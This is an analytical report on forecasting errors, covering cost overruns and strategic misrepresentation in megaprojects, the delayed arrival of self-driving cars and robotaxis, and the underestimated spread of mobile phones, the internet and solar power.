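Promoters of public works often have a reason to deliberately understate cost or time, which is to win approval or money. This practice is called strategic misrepresentation. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, including one with a planner who had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost estimates. A local politician wanted the numbers to win a federal grant, and later blamed the staff for getting them wrong. In a separate set of interviews, another planner said that planners often know "that the budget is too low" but find it hard to tell politicians.

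An early underestimate can help get a project built even after people discover it. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, advised starting to dig a hole and making it so big that "there's no alternative to coming up with the money". HS2 illustrates the incentive, though not deceit. The Department for Transport calculated that if it had known the current costs in 2020, it would have expected only 30 to 40 pence of benefit per pound. It now expects £1.50 to £6.40 per pound from finishing the line, because that calculation excludes money already spent and accounts for the cost of canceling.

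Deception and sincere optimism can both produce a budget that proves too low, so the size of an overrun does not show which was responsible. Private estimates would help distinguish them. If a promoter's internal figure was higher than the published one, the promoter misled people, whereas if the two matched, the optimism was probably sincere. Comparing estimates by people who pay for overruns with estimates by people who do not would also help, because deception should mostly disappear when the estimator pays, but sincere optimism should remain. Reactor manufacturers lost money on fixed-price contracts in the 1960s, which suggests sincere optimism, unless they were knowingly selling at a loss to build a market.

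Budgets can also be too low on average even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten proposed bridges will each cost $100 million, but the estimates vary randomly between $80 million and $120 million. If a government builds the three with the lowest estimates, all three will probably go over budget. Researchers can rarely measure this effect because they would need to know what the rejected projects would have cost.

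### The dispute over the statistics

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news". They mainly criticized his 2002 study of 258 transport projects, which found that 86% went over budget and that the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues published an equally irritated reply in the same journal.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the sample did not represent transport projects in general. The reply concedes this, as the 2002 study had, but argues that actual performance is probably worse than the sample suggests, because well-run organizations keep better records and share them more willingly. That is plausible, but some of Flyvbjerg's figures come from auditors' reports, and auditors have good reason to examine projects already in trouble. This could bias the sample the other way, and nobody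 has measured which effect is larger.

They also argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and preferred to measure from the signing of contracts. Flyvbjerg's side answers that the later baseline is right for judging contractors and the earlier one for judging the decision. The reply is convincing on this point, since a budget drawn up after approval could not have informed the decision. But overruns are harder to interpret when governments improve a design after approving it. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) records that the managers of two Scandinavian bridge and tunnel links objected to counting the cost of politically approved changes, such as environmental protection, as overrun. An overrun that includes such changes still shows that the budget was wrong, but part of the extra money paid for improvements.

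Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited a finding by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, that most projects came in close to their announced costs. The reply points out that the institute had no early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of them had overrun early on. The institute also dropped 56 of the 542 projects in its larger dataset because their overruns were extreme. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 95% of them, even though it measured overruns only from the contract stage.

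Other researchers have found smaller average overruns than Flyvbjerg did. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports a mean of 16.5%, with outcomes from 40% under budget to 164% over. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a study by James Odeck with a mean of 7.9%. In Flyvbjerg's own larger database, about half of all 11,011 projects overran. This is a reason for caution about the popular claim that nine in ten projects do, though the claim may be true of large transport projects.

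The two sides also disagree about causes. Love emphasizes scope changes and project complexity, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018). Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accept that scope changes raise costs, but argue that planners know these changes are common and still allow too little for them. They add that honest mistakes about scope should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that the 2002 data rule out such a balance. The data do rule out purely random error in the projects that went ahead, but not honest estimates followed by the selection of projects that looked cheap. The missed work on HS2 fits Flyvbjerg's account better than Love's, because the railway needed that work from the start.

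### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is meant to correct low estimates, whatever their cause. A planner finds similar completed projects, calculates how far each exceeded its budget, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. In the table above, 27% of rail projects exceeded their budgets by more than half. A government willing to accept a 27% risk of an overrun on a new railway would therefore add 50% to the estimate.

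Adding 50% to the £44.6 billion approved for HS2 in 2020 gives about £67 billion. That is still below the current cost range of £70.9–82.2 billion, but much closer to it than the approved budget was.

The Olympic figures allow a rough test of the method. The median overrun for the 14 Games listed from 1968 to 2006 was about 128%. All nine Games from 2008 to 2024 exceeded their original budgets. If organizers had raised each budget by 128%, five Games would have cost less than the new budget and four would have cost more, with Tokyo almost exactly on budget. The correction removes the bias but leaves large errors. Rio would still have cost about twice its budget, while the budgets for Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018 would have been more than twice the actual cost. The test slightly favors the method, because cities set their budgets years in advance, before the final costs of the most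 recent Games were known.

In 2016, Batselier and Vanhoucke compared the method with standard project-management techniques on records of real projects and found that it forecast both cost and time best. The 1992 projection of Shuttle costs, based on the program's own record, was fairly accurate, which is consistent with their finding.

The method works less well when nobody has built anything similar. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how fusion planners have begun to use it even though no fusion plant has been completed. The mean overrun is 120% if they choose nuclear power as the reference class and 18% if they choose large fossil-fuel plants. Promoters can also defeat the correction by submitting a lower initial estimate, and builders who know about a generous reserve may find ways to spend it.

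### Hirschman's defense of ignorance

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulty can be useful. After visiting 11 development projects financed by the World Bank, he suggested that planners also underestimate how creatively they will respond when things go wrong. The two mistakes can offset each other. Suppose a dam is expected to cost $100 million and produce benefits worth $130 million. It ends up costing $150 million, but the engineers' solutions raise its benefits to $170 million. If the planners had known the true cost but not what the engineers would invent, they would have rejected a worthwhile dam. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand.

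One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The bamboo it relied on flowered and died, and its managers found other supplies. The Sydney Opera House also supports his argument. It cost 15 times its budget and would surely not have been built if planners had known that in advance, but it is now among the most famous buildings in the world.

*What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) rejects the theory as unfounded. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later tested it on about 2,000 projects and found that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only about a fifth of them. The project researcher Lavagnon Ika has called this kind of test a straw man. Official records of benefits mostly cover those that someone forecast, such as passengers carried, so the test may miss others, such as the lasting value of skills learned on the job.

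The evidence favors Flyvbjerg on how often the Hiding Hand helps. Hirschman showed that it can help, but he had too few cases to show that it usually does. If creativity regularly made up for extra cost, far more projects should produce larger benefits than promised. The projects that do may still include some of the most valuable, which a simple count weights the same as any other.

### Why solar and wind farms overrun least

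A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels, which makes its cost easier to predict. Factories do much of the work under controlled conditions, and installers repeat the same few tasks until they become good at them. If one panel is faulty, they can replace it without redesigning the rest, whereas tunnelers who hit unexpected rock may have to change the whole plan.

Errors in the cost of separate units also partly cancel out. If the cost of a typical unit differs from its estimate by 30%, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the total cost of *n* units is 30% divided by the square root of *n*. For 100 wind turbines that is 3%, while a single large reactor has no other units to offset its error. Errors with a shared cause, such as a rise in the price of every turbine, don't cancel out, which is one reason wind farms still overrun by 12% on average.

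Farms also take less time to build, so less can change before they open. The owner can often sell electricity from the finished part of a farm, whereas a railway with a missing tunnel is worth very little. Alexander told Parliament that canceling HS2 and repairing the land could cost as much as finishing the railway.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call solar cells, wind turbines, pipes and the parts of transmission lines "modular natives", meaning building blocks designed from the start to be repeated. Projects made from them overran by 12% on average, compared with 54% for all others. But nobody has a reliable way to measure how modular a project is, and the modular group consists of the four project types with the lowest mean overruns, so the comparison is partly circular. It also reflects solar and wind less than it seems to, because pipelines make up 71% of the modular group. Pipelines performed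 almost the same as roads, which are in the non-modular group. IT projects make up just over half of the non-modular group.

The contrast between renewable energy and reactors also appears without this classification. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* reports that 61% of solar projects and 45% of wind projects finished on or under budget, compared with 3% of nuclear plants. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a separate database, assembled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and his colleagues, of 401 electricity projects built between 1936 and 2014. More than three quarters of them went over budget, but wind and solar farms carried much less financial risk than dams and reactors.

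## Self-driving cars

Forecasters in the 2010s greatly underestimated how long it would take to make the software for self-driving cars reliable enough. The cars looked easy to deploy widely because, like solar panels, they can be mass-produced and added a few at a time, in this case to taxi fleets. But they have to be more reliable than solar panels, because a driving error can kill someone rather than just lose some electricity.

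Their forecasts promised four different things:

- A demonstration, meaning one trip without human control. Google managed this in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel or pedals.
- A paid service in one area. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.
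- A car for private buyers. Nobody can yet buy one that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go.
- Most miles driven. Driverless cars are nowhere near this in any country.

### The forecasts

The table scores some of the best-known optimistic forecasts, followed by those of two cautious forecasters, Rodney Brooks and Todd Litman. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated forecasts in January 2018 and reviews them every year, most fully in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Litman is a transport analyst in Canada. "At least" marks events that had not clearly happened by December 2026.

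| Forecast | What it promised | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Service in one area | 1.6 |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015: his team is committed to his son not needing a driver's license in four and a half years | Car for private use | At least 2.6 |
| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced car without a steering wheel, working in a ride service in 2021 | Paid service | At least 1.9 |
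| John Zimmer, Lyft president, September 2016: driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Most of one company's rides | At least 2.0 |
| Zimmer, same essay: private car ownership will all but end in major US cities by 2025 | Most miles | At least 1.1 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Demonstration | At least 7.7 |
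| RethinkX, May 2017: shared driverless cars will carry 95% of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of approval | Most miles | At least 0.7 |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017: a driverless ride service in dense cities in 2019 | Paid service | 2.2 |
| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Paid service on a huge scale | At least 4.5 |
| Brooks, January 2018: a driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a major US city, not before 2032 | Service in one area | At most 0.5, if remote help is allowed |
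| Brooks, January 2018: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | Service in many areas | Too early to score |
| Litman, 2018: driverless cars common and affordable in the 2040s to 2060s | Most miles | Too early to score |

Some of these scores depend on generous readings. GM's score is based on the first paid driverless rides that its subsidiary Cruise gave in San Francisco in June 2022, although GM had promised a service "at scale", which Cruise never reached. On the last day of 2025, a Tesla owner reported driving from Los Angeles to South Carolina without touching the controls. He sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Musk's ratio is 7.7 if this trip counts as his demonstration; otherwise it is still rising.

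The median of the nine optimistic forecasts is at least 2.0. These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so the typical forecast of the time may have been more accurate. Brooks lists 20 predictions by executives, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled. He chose the predictions to illustrate the hype, so they too may be less accurate than the typical forecast.

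Brooks mostly predicted that things would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and such a forecast can be proved wrong only if the event comes early. He took more risk when he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from mid-2026, he calls that expectation too optimistic because almost no city has even considered the idea.

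RethinkX, a think tank, made the most idealized forecast of the group. It calculated that a ride in a shared electric robotaxi would cost between a tenth and a quarter as much per mile as driving a newly bought car, and it expected people to switch quickly to save money, within ten years of regulatory approval. But US states make their own rules, and California has approved robotaxis area by area, so a defender of the forecast could choose when the ten years began. The cost estimate is easier to check. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, while an Uber with a human driver cost $15.58.

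### Why a good demonstration said little

In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. They steered the remaining distance, about 50 miles, themselves, and the van would probably have crashed in the first of those miles if they had not.

A demonstration is short, and its organizers choose the route and the weather. A car that needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles has a 99% chance of completing a 10-mile demonstration without trouble. An owner who rode 12,000 miles a year in it would need rescuing about once a month.

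The difficult cases are often ones no organizer would think to include. In November 2025 a truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside Brooks's house, on a steep San Francisco street, when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up, but it tried to pass twice more. He thinks a human driver would have understood the situation and turned around. The Waymo eventually turned around, probably after a remote worker told it to.

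Deaths are so rare that even years of testing reveal little about them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how much driving it would take to show that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *R* be the probability of driving one mile without a death, and *C* the confidence required. The number of miles a fleet must drive without a single death is then

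*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

For 95% confidence, the required distance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about −3.0 / −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. Average human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance and would have a 5% chance of causing none, so a fleet that causes none is probably safer than they are.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

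Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. A car ten times as deadly per mile as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of matching that record. The cars also had trained people ready to take over. So the executives who made forecasts in 2016 and 2017 had almost no evidence about the failures that mattered most.

*Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 300 million driverless miles by late October 2026. That exceeds the 275 million miles the calculation requires, but that figure assumes no deaths. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists a January 2025 crash that killed one person and involved an empty Waymo. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and in this crash a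 speeding car had run into stopped traffic.

Less severe crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo reports that in 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers in the same areas. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison excludes freeways and none of the cities gets much snow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by an insurance industry institute, covers about 50 million miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo has therefore shown that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, which forecasts made about a decade earlier had taken for granted.

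### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, including about 1,200 in the San Francisco area (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

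Tesla is much further behind. It began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car. Its fleet there appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The next month, Tesla reported that it had driven one million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). For one week in October, Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo, but Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

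Tesla has also said that it may deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that these customers would not be able to use it, so the deliveries would not fulfill the promise of a driverless car for private buyers.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 in its busiest week that autumn. That put it roughly level with Waymo at the time. Pony.ai, a smaller rival of Apollo Go, had just under 1,000 robotaxis that November.

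Waymo's growth has slowed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. The figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000, so the extrapolation was about 2.5 times the actual figure. Extending a growth curve can predict growth that is too fast even for a service that is succeeding.

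The forecasts about most miles driven look far worse. Waymo rides in California average 4.25 miles. If rides elsewhere are similar, half a million a week comes to about 110 million miles a year, or one in every 27,000 miles that Americans drive. To reach RethinkX's 95% by the end of 2030, Waymo's mileage would have to double about every three months. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025. Even if it tripled them every year, it would need about nine years to reach 95%, for a timing ratio of 1.4. In California, its rides in September 2026 were up 50% on a year earlier. At that rate it would need 25 years, for a ratio of 2.5.

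### What held them up

Technical problems explain most of the early delay. By 2018, Arizona allowed driverless cars on its roads without the series of permits that California required. If regulation had been the main obstacle, Ford, Lyft and GM could have started there on time. Even Waymo, the leading company, did not open its driverless service to the public there until late 2020, and then only in the Phoenix suburbs. Baidu reached a similar scale at about the same time under very different regulators, which also suggests that the technology determined the timing.

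Regulation mattered more for cars without steering wheels, because US safety standards were written for cars with drivers. GM designed one for Cruise and gave up on it in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. But restrictions are often a response to technical failures. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into closed construction zones. Waymo had already stopped its freeway service in May over similar incidents and resumed it after making changes, but the changes did not solve the problem.

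The collapse of Cruise shows how these causes can combine. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, and its software misclassified the collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. GM halted the service nationwide. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM closed the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

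A technical failure started Cruise's crisis, the company's lack of openness made it worse, and cost ended the business. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow in the same city under the same regulators, so neither strict rules nor local hostility can fully explain Cruise's failure.

The vehicles and the people who look after them are still expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, groups Waymo with several smaller businesses, and the group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hong does not give Waymo's share of the loss. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), which analyzes data from the state's taxi regulator, reports that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter.

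Mapping slows the expansion of robotaxis but no longer seems to prevent it. Waymo begins in a new city by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, as AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes. Waymo went from 5 US cities at the end of 2025 to 15 by the end of October 2026, so this work probably takes months rather than years. Mapping is a bigger obstacle to a private car that can go anywhere, because someone would have to map everywhere and keep the maps current.

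The effect of public trust is the hardest to measure. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that backlash from a crash could stop the industry. In 2023, a crash stopped Cruise, the industry's second-largest American company. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect self-driving cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Yet people in San Francisco kept riding in Waymos after the Cruise crash, so distrust seems to affect companies more through regulators and investors than through a shortage of passengers.

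### Does remote help count?

Brooks argues that the companies have still not delivered the self-driving car they promised. Waymo relies on customer agents to answer calls from riders, remote workers to guide cars through situations the software cannot handle, and gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights at many intersections. So many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the remote staff could not keep up, and Waymos blocked intersections across the city. Brooks also points out that these workers reduce the savings from not having a driver, which were the main commercial reason to build robotaxis.

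Newer figures suggest that robotaxis need little remote help. In his January 2026 review, Brooks wrote that they are believed to need help every few miles, which matches what The New York Times reported about Cruise in 2023. Hubbard gives 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles of Waymo driving in California, or one every 206 miles. The rate of assistance may be higher if cars also get advice without stopping. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. A conventional taxi fleet would need a driver in every car on the road, so most of the driving labor has gone, but robotaxis still need people to clean, charge and repair them.

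The remote help that cars still need matters most when many of them request it at once, as in the power outage. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they would request help less often. Remote help will look like a temporary support if Waymo can keep reducing these requests as the fleet grows, but Brooks will have been right that it hides a basic limit if new kinds of emergency keep overwhelming the staff.

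Robotaxi service arrived late but is growing, and defenders of the optimists are right that this supports the direction of their forecasts. Brooks agrees that Waymo may well succeed. But being right about the direction did little to help GM and Ford, which had invested according to the forecast dates and had both left the robotaxi business by the end of 2024.

Allowing remote help changes Brooks's score more than the executives'. If it is allowed, GM's timing ratio is 2.2, and Brooks was wrong that no taxi service would cover part of a major city before 2032, since Waymo had one in San Francisco by 2024. If it is not allowed, Brooks's forecast could still be correct, and GM's ratio is at least 4.3, so GM's forecast was too fast under either standard. Brooks allows remote help in judging his forecast about 50 cities, which he still expects to be correct. In mid-2026 he reasoned that Waymo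 would reach 10 cities that year and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo had reached 15 by October, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold.

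## Mobile phones, the internet and solar power

Forecasters expected driverless cars too soon, but many underestimated how quickly mobile phones, the internet and solar power would spread. The largest underestimate was off by a factor of more than a hundred.

### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

In the usual story, the telephone company AT&T hired the consulting firm McKinsey in 1980 to estimate how many Americans would have a mobile phone in 2000. McKinsey estimated 900,000, and AT&T decided the business was not worth pursuing. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* tells the story this way and gives the actual number as 109 million. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, presents the 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world, but the older accounts all refer to the United States.

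The earliest dated version seems to be from August 1993, in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion*, which mentions an unnamed consultant's study predicting 900,000 subscribers "nationwide". Other accounts credit AT&T itself. In the mid-1990s, the marketing scholars Sheth and Sisodia attributed the number to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. According to Covell, in *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, the cable television operator Craig McCaw found it in 1981 in a document that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves. These accounts are compatible if McKinsey supplied a number that AT&T then used. But none of them reproduces the document, so the number is better supported than McKinsey's part in it.

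The industry counted about 97 million US subscribers in mid-2000 and 109 million at the end of the year, so the forecast's level ratio is less than 0.01. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn’t* (1999) reports that the country passed 1 million subscribers less than four years after commercial service began in October 1983, so the timing ratio is about a third.

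It is less clear that the forecast made AT&T give up on mobile phones. According to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, AT&T offered in 1979 to build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years, and its subsidiary won the first licenses. AT&T lost the business in 1984, when an antitrust settlement split off its local telephone companies and cellular service went with them. The low forecast may have made AT&T less willing to fight to keep it.

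McCaw saw the same number and started buying licenses, which then cost about $4.50 per person in the area they covered. He used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend him money against the licenses. By 1989 his company was paying $350 per person, and in 1993 AT&T agreed to buy the company for $12.6 billion.

### Other forecasts of mobile phones

Other forecasters also expected too few subscribers, though none of these errors was as large.

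| Forecast | Subscribers forecast | Actual | Level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many early estimates, for the US in 1990 | Under 1 million | About 5 million | Under 0.2 |
| Analysts in 1993, for the US in 1997 | 25 million | About 55 million | 0.45 |
| Industry in the mid-1990s, for the world in 1998 | Well over 100 million | About 320 million | Above 0.3 |

RCR Wireless reported the two US forecasts. Sheth and Sisodia reported the world forecast, which they considered conservative. In Chicago, the first US city with commercial service, the operator projected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year. It had 4,000 to 5,000 orders within a week, according to Gregson in *Cellular licenses*. The FCC wrote in 1995 that nobody in 1981 had predicted how popular the service would become.

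The early forecasters were thinking of a car phone for business executives. Sheth and Sisodia put the price of a handheld phone at about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and under $100 ten years later, and many operators gave phones away to customers who signed a contract. The average monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70. People buying for personal use made up 25% of phone sales in 1988 and almost 47% of customers in 1994. A forecaster could have correctly estimated how many executives would pay 1983 prices and still have missed most of the eventual market.

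### How little early growth reveals

The analysts of 1993 had ten years of subscriber data and still missed by more than half. The usual mathematical description of diffusion, the logistic curve, helps to explain why. It gives the number of users in year *t* as

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

*K* is the final number of users, *r* sets the speed of early growth, and *t*₀ is the year when half of the eventual users have joined. The curve is S-shaped: growth is nearly exponential at first, is fastest at *t*₀, and then slows as the market fills up.

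Long before *t*₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately

*N*(*t*) ≈ *K* exp(−*rt*₀) exp(*rt*).

Forecasters can estimate *r* and the product *K* exp(−*rt*₀) from early data, but they can barely distinguish a small market that will fill soon from a large one that will fill later. Suppose two technologies each have 10,000 users in year 0 and an *r* of 0.4, or early growth of about 49% a year. One will eventually have 10 million users and the other 100 million.

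| Year | Users if *K* is 10 million | Users if *K* is 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 73,400 | 73,800 |
| 10 | 518,000 | 543,000 |
| 15 | 2.9 million | 3.9 million |
| 20 | 7.5 million | 23.0 million |
| 30 | 9.9 million | 94.2 million |

After ten years the small and large markets differ by only 5%, which a counting error or one slow year could easily hide. The small market reaches its midpoint in year 17 and the large one in year 23, so a final level ten times higher delays the midpoint by less than six years.

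Real forecasters face a harder problem, because they also have to estimate *r* and because *K* rises when prices fall. They can fit an S-curve closely to the early data and still learn almost nothing about where it will level off. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, list overfitting, biased data selection and ad hoc assumptions among the common faults of technology forecasts, and examine a model of solar and wind growth in detail as an example. Forecasters have to estimate *K* mainly by judging who will want the product and at what price, which they misjudged for mobile phones.

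### The internet's skeptics

Three well-known skeptics of the 1990s made claims about the internet that are specific enough to check, at least in part.

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in Newsweek that online databases would not replace the daily newspaper, and he scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. About 14% of American adults were online that year, and about two thirds were ten years later. Online shopping grew more slowly, reaching only about 2% of US retail sales in 2005 and about 16% in 2024. Stoll gave no dates, so his claims have no timing ratio, but trusting him for the next ten years would have cost a shopkeeper little and a newspaper owner much more.

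Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, predicted in a December 1995 column that the internet would collapse catastrophically during 1996. The internet had outages but did not collapse. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words, and in 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and ate it in front of an audience.

The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically. He thought it would be clear by about 2005 that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. The number of users worldwide rose from roughly 190 million in 1998 to about 1 billion in 2005, so he was wrong about growth unless he meant only the percentage rate, which did fall. His economic claim is harder to judge because nobody has a good estimate of what the fax machine contributed. Oliner and Sichel calculated that online sales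 had added very little to US productivity by 1999, but most economists would now call the comparison with the fax machine badly wrong.

These predictions, like the best-known forecasts of self-driving cars, are famous partly because they failed. Many investors at the time made the opposite mistake.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives and officials often said that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, collected examples in *Internet traffic growth*. BusinessWeek printed the claim in October 2000, and Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko noted that nobody had offered hard data to support the claim. His later *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* associates the 100-day version with UUNet, a large network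 operator, and its parent company, WorldCom.

In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko estimated that traffic was actually growing by about 100% a year, or doubling annually. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by 12.5 each year.

The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. Traffic on the main US networks grew from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling every three or four months. It then went back to roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s, and reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Extending the 100-day doubling from the end of 1996 would have given about 37 million terabytes a month, which is 1,100 to 1,900 times the actual traffic. This error is far larger than the one in AT&T's forecast of 900,000 phones, and it would have built up in only four years.

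Simple arithmetic would have shown that the claim of internet traffic doubling every 90 days was implausible. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, calculated that six years of such growth would multiply traffic by 16 million. Even with 500 million users, each would have had to receive 1.5 megabits per second around the clock. Most people were then using slow telephone modems for about an hour a day.

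The claim was hard to check because the US government had stopped running the main network in 1995 and the private companies that took over did not publish their traffic figures. Odlyzko argues in *Internet Traffic Growth* that such myths inflated the technology bubble. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than customers needed, and much of it stayed unused for years. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July. Accounting fraud on a huge scale also contributed to WorldCom's collapse.

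Traffic that doubles every year is still growing extraordinarily fast, and expecting that rate would have justified building quickly. The companies that failed were right that the internet would transform communications, but they had borrowed so much that they needed traffic to grow even faster.

### Projections of solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. A study of the editions from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate but that it had greatly underestimated solar power.

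*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the mistake. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations and projected that installations would stay about the same, but they rose again the next year.

The table compares projections by the IEA and two commercial forecasters with the capacity that installers added.

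| Forecast | Capacity added per year | Actual | Level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2016 | About 50 GW | About 75 GW in 2016 | 0.7 |
| IEA, 2018 | Declining slowly to 90 GW in 2035 | About 600 GW in 2024 | About 0.16 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 120–125 GW through 2024 | About 600 GW in 2024 | 0.2 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW in 2021 | About 175 GW in 2021 | 0.7–0.9 |

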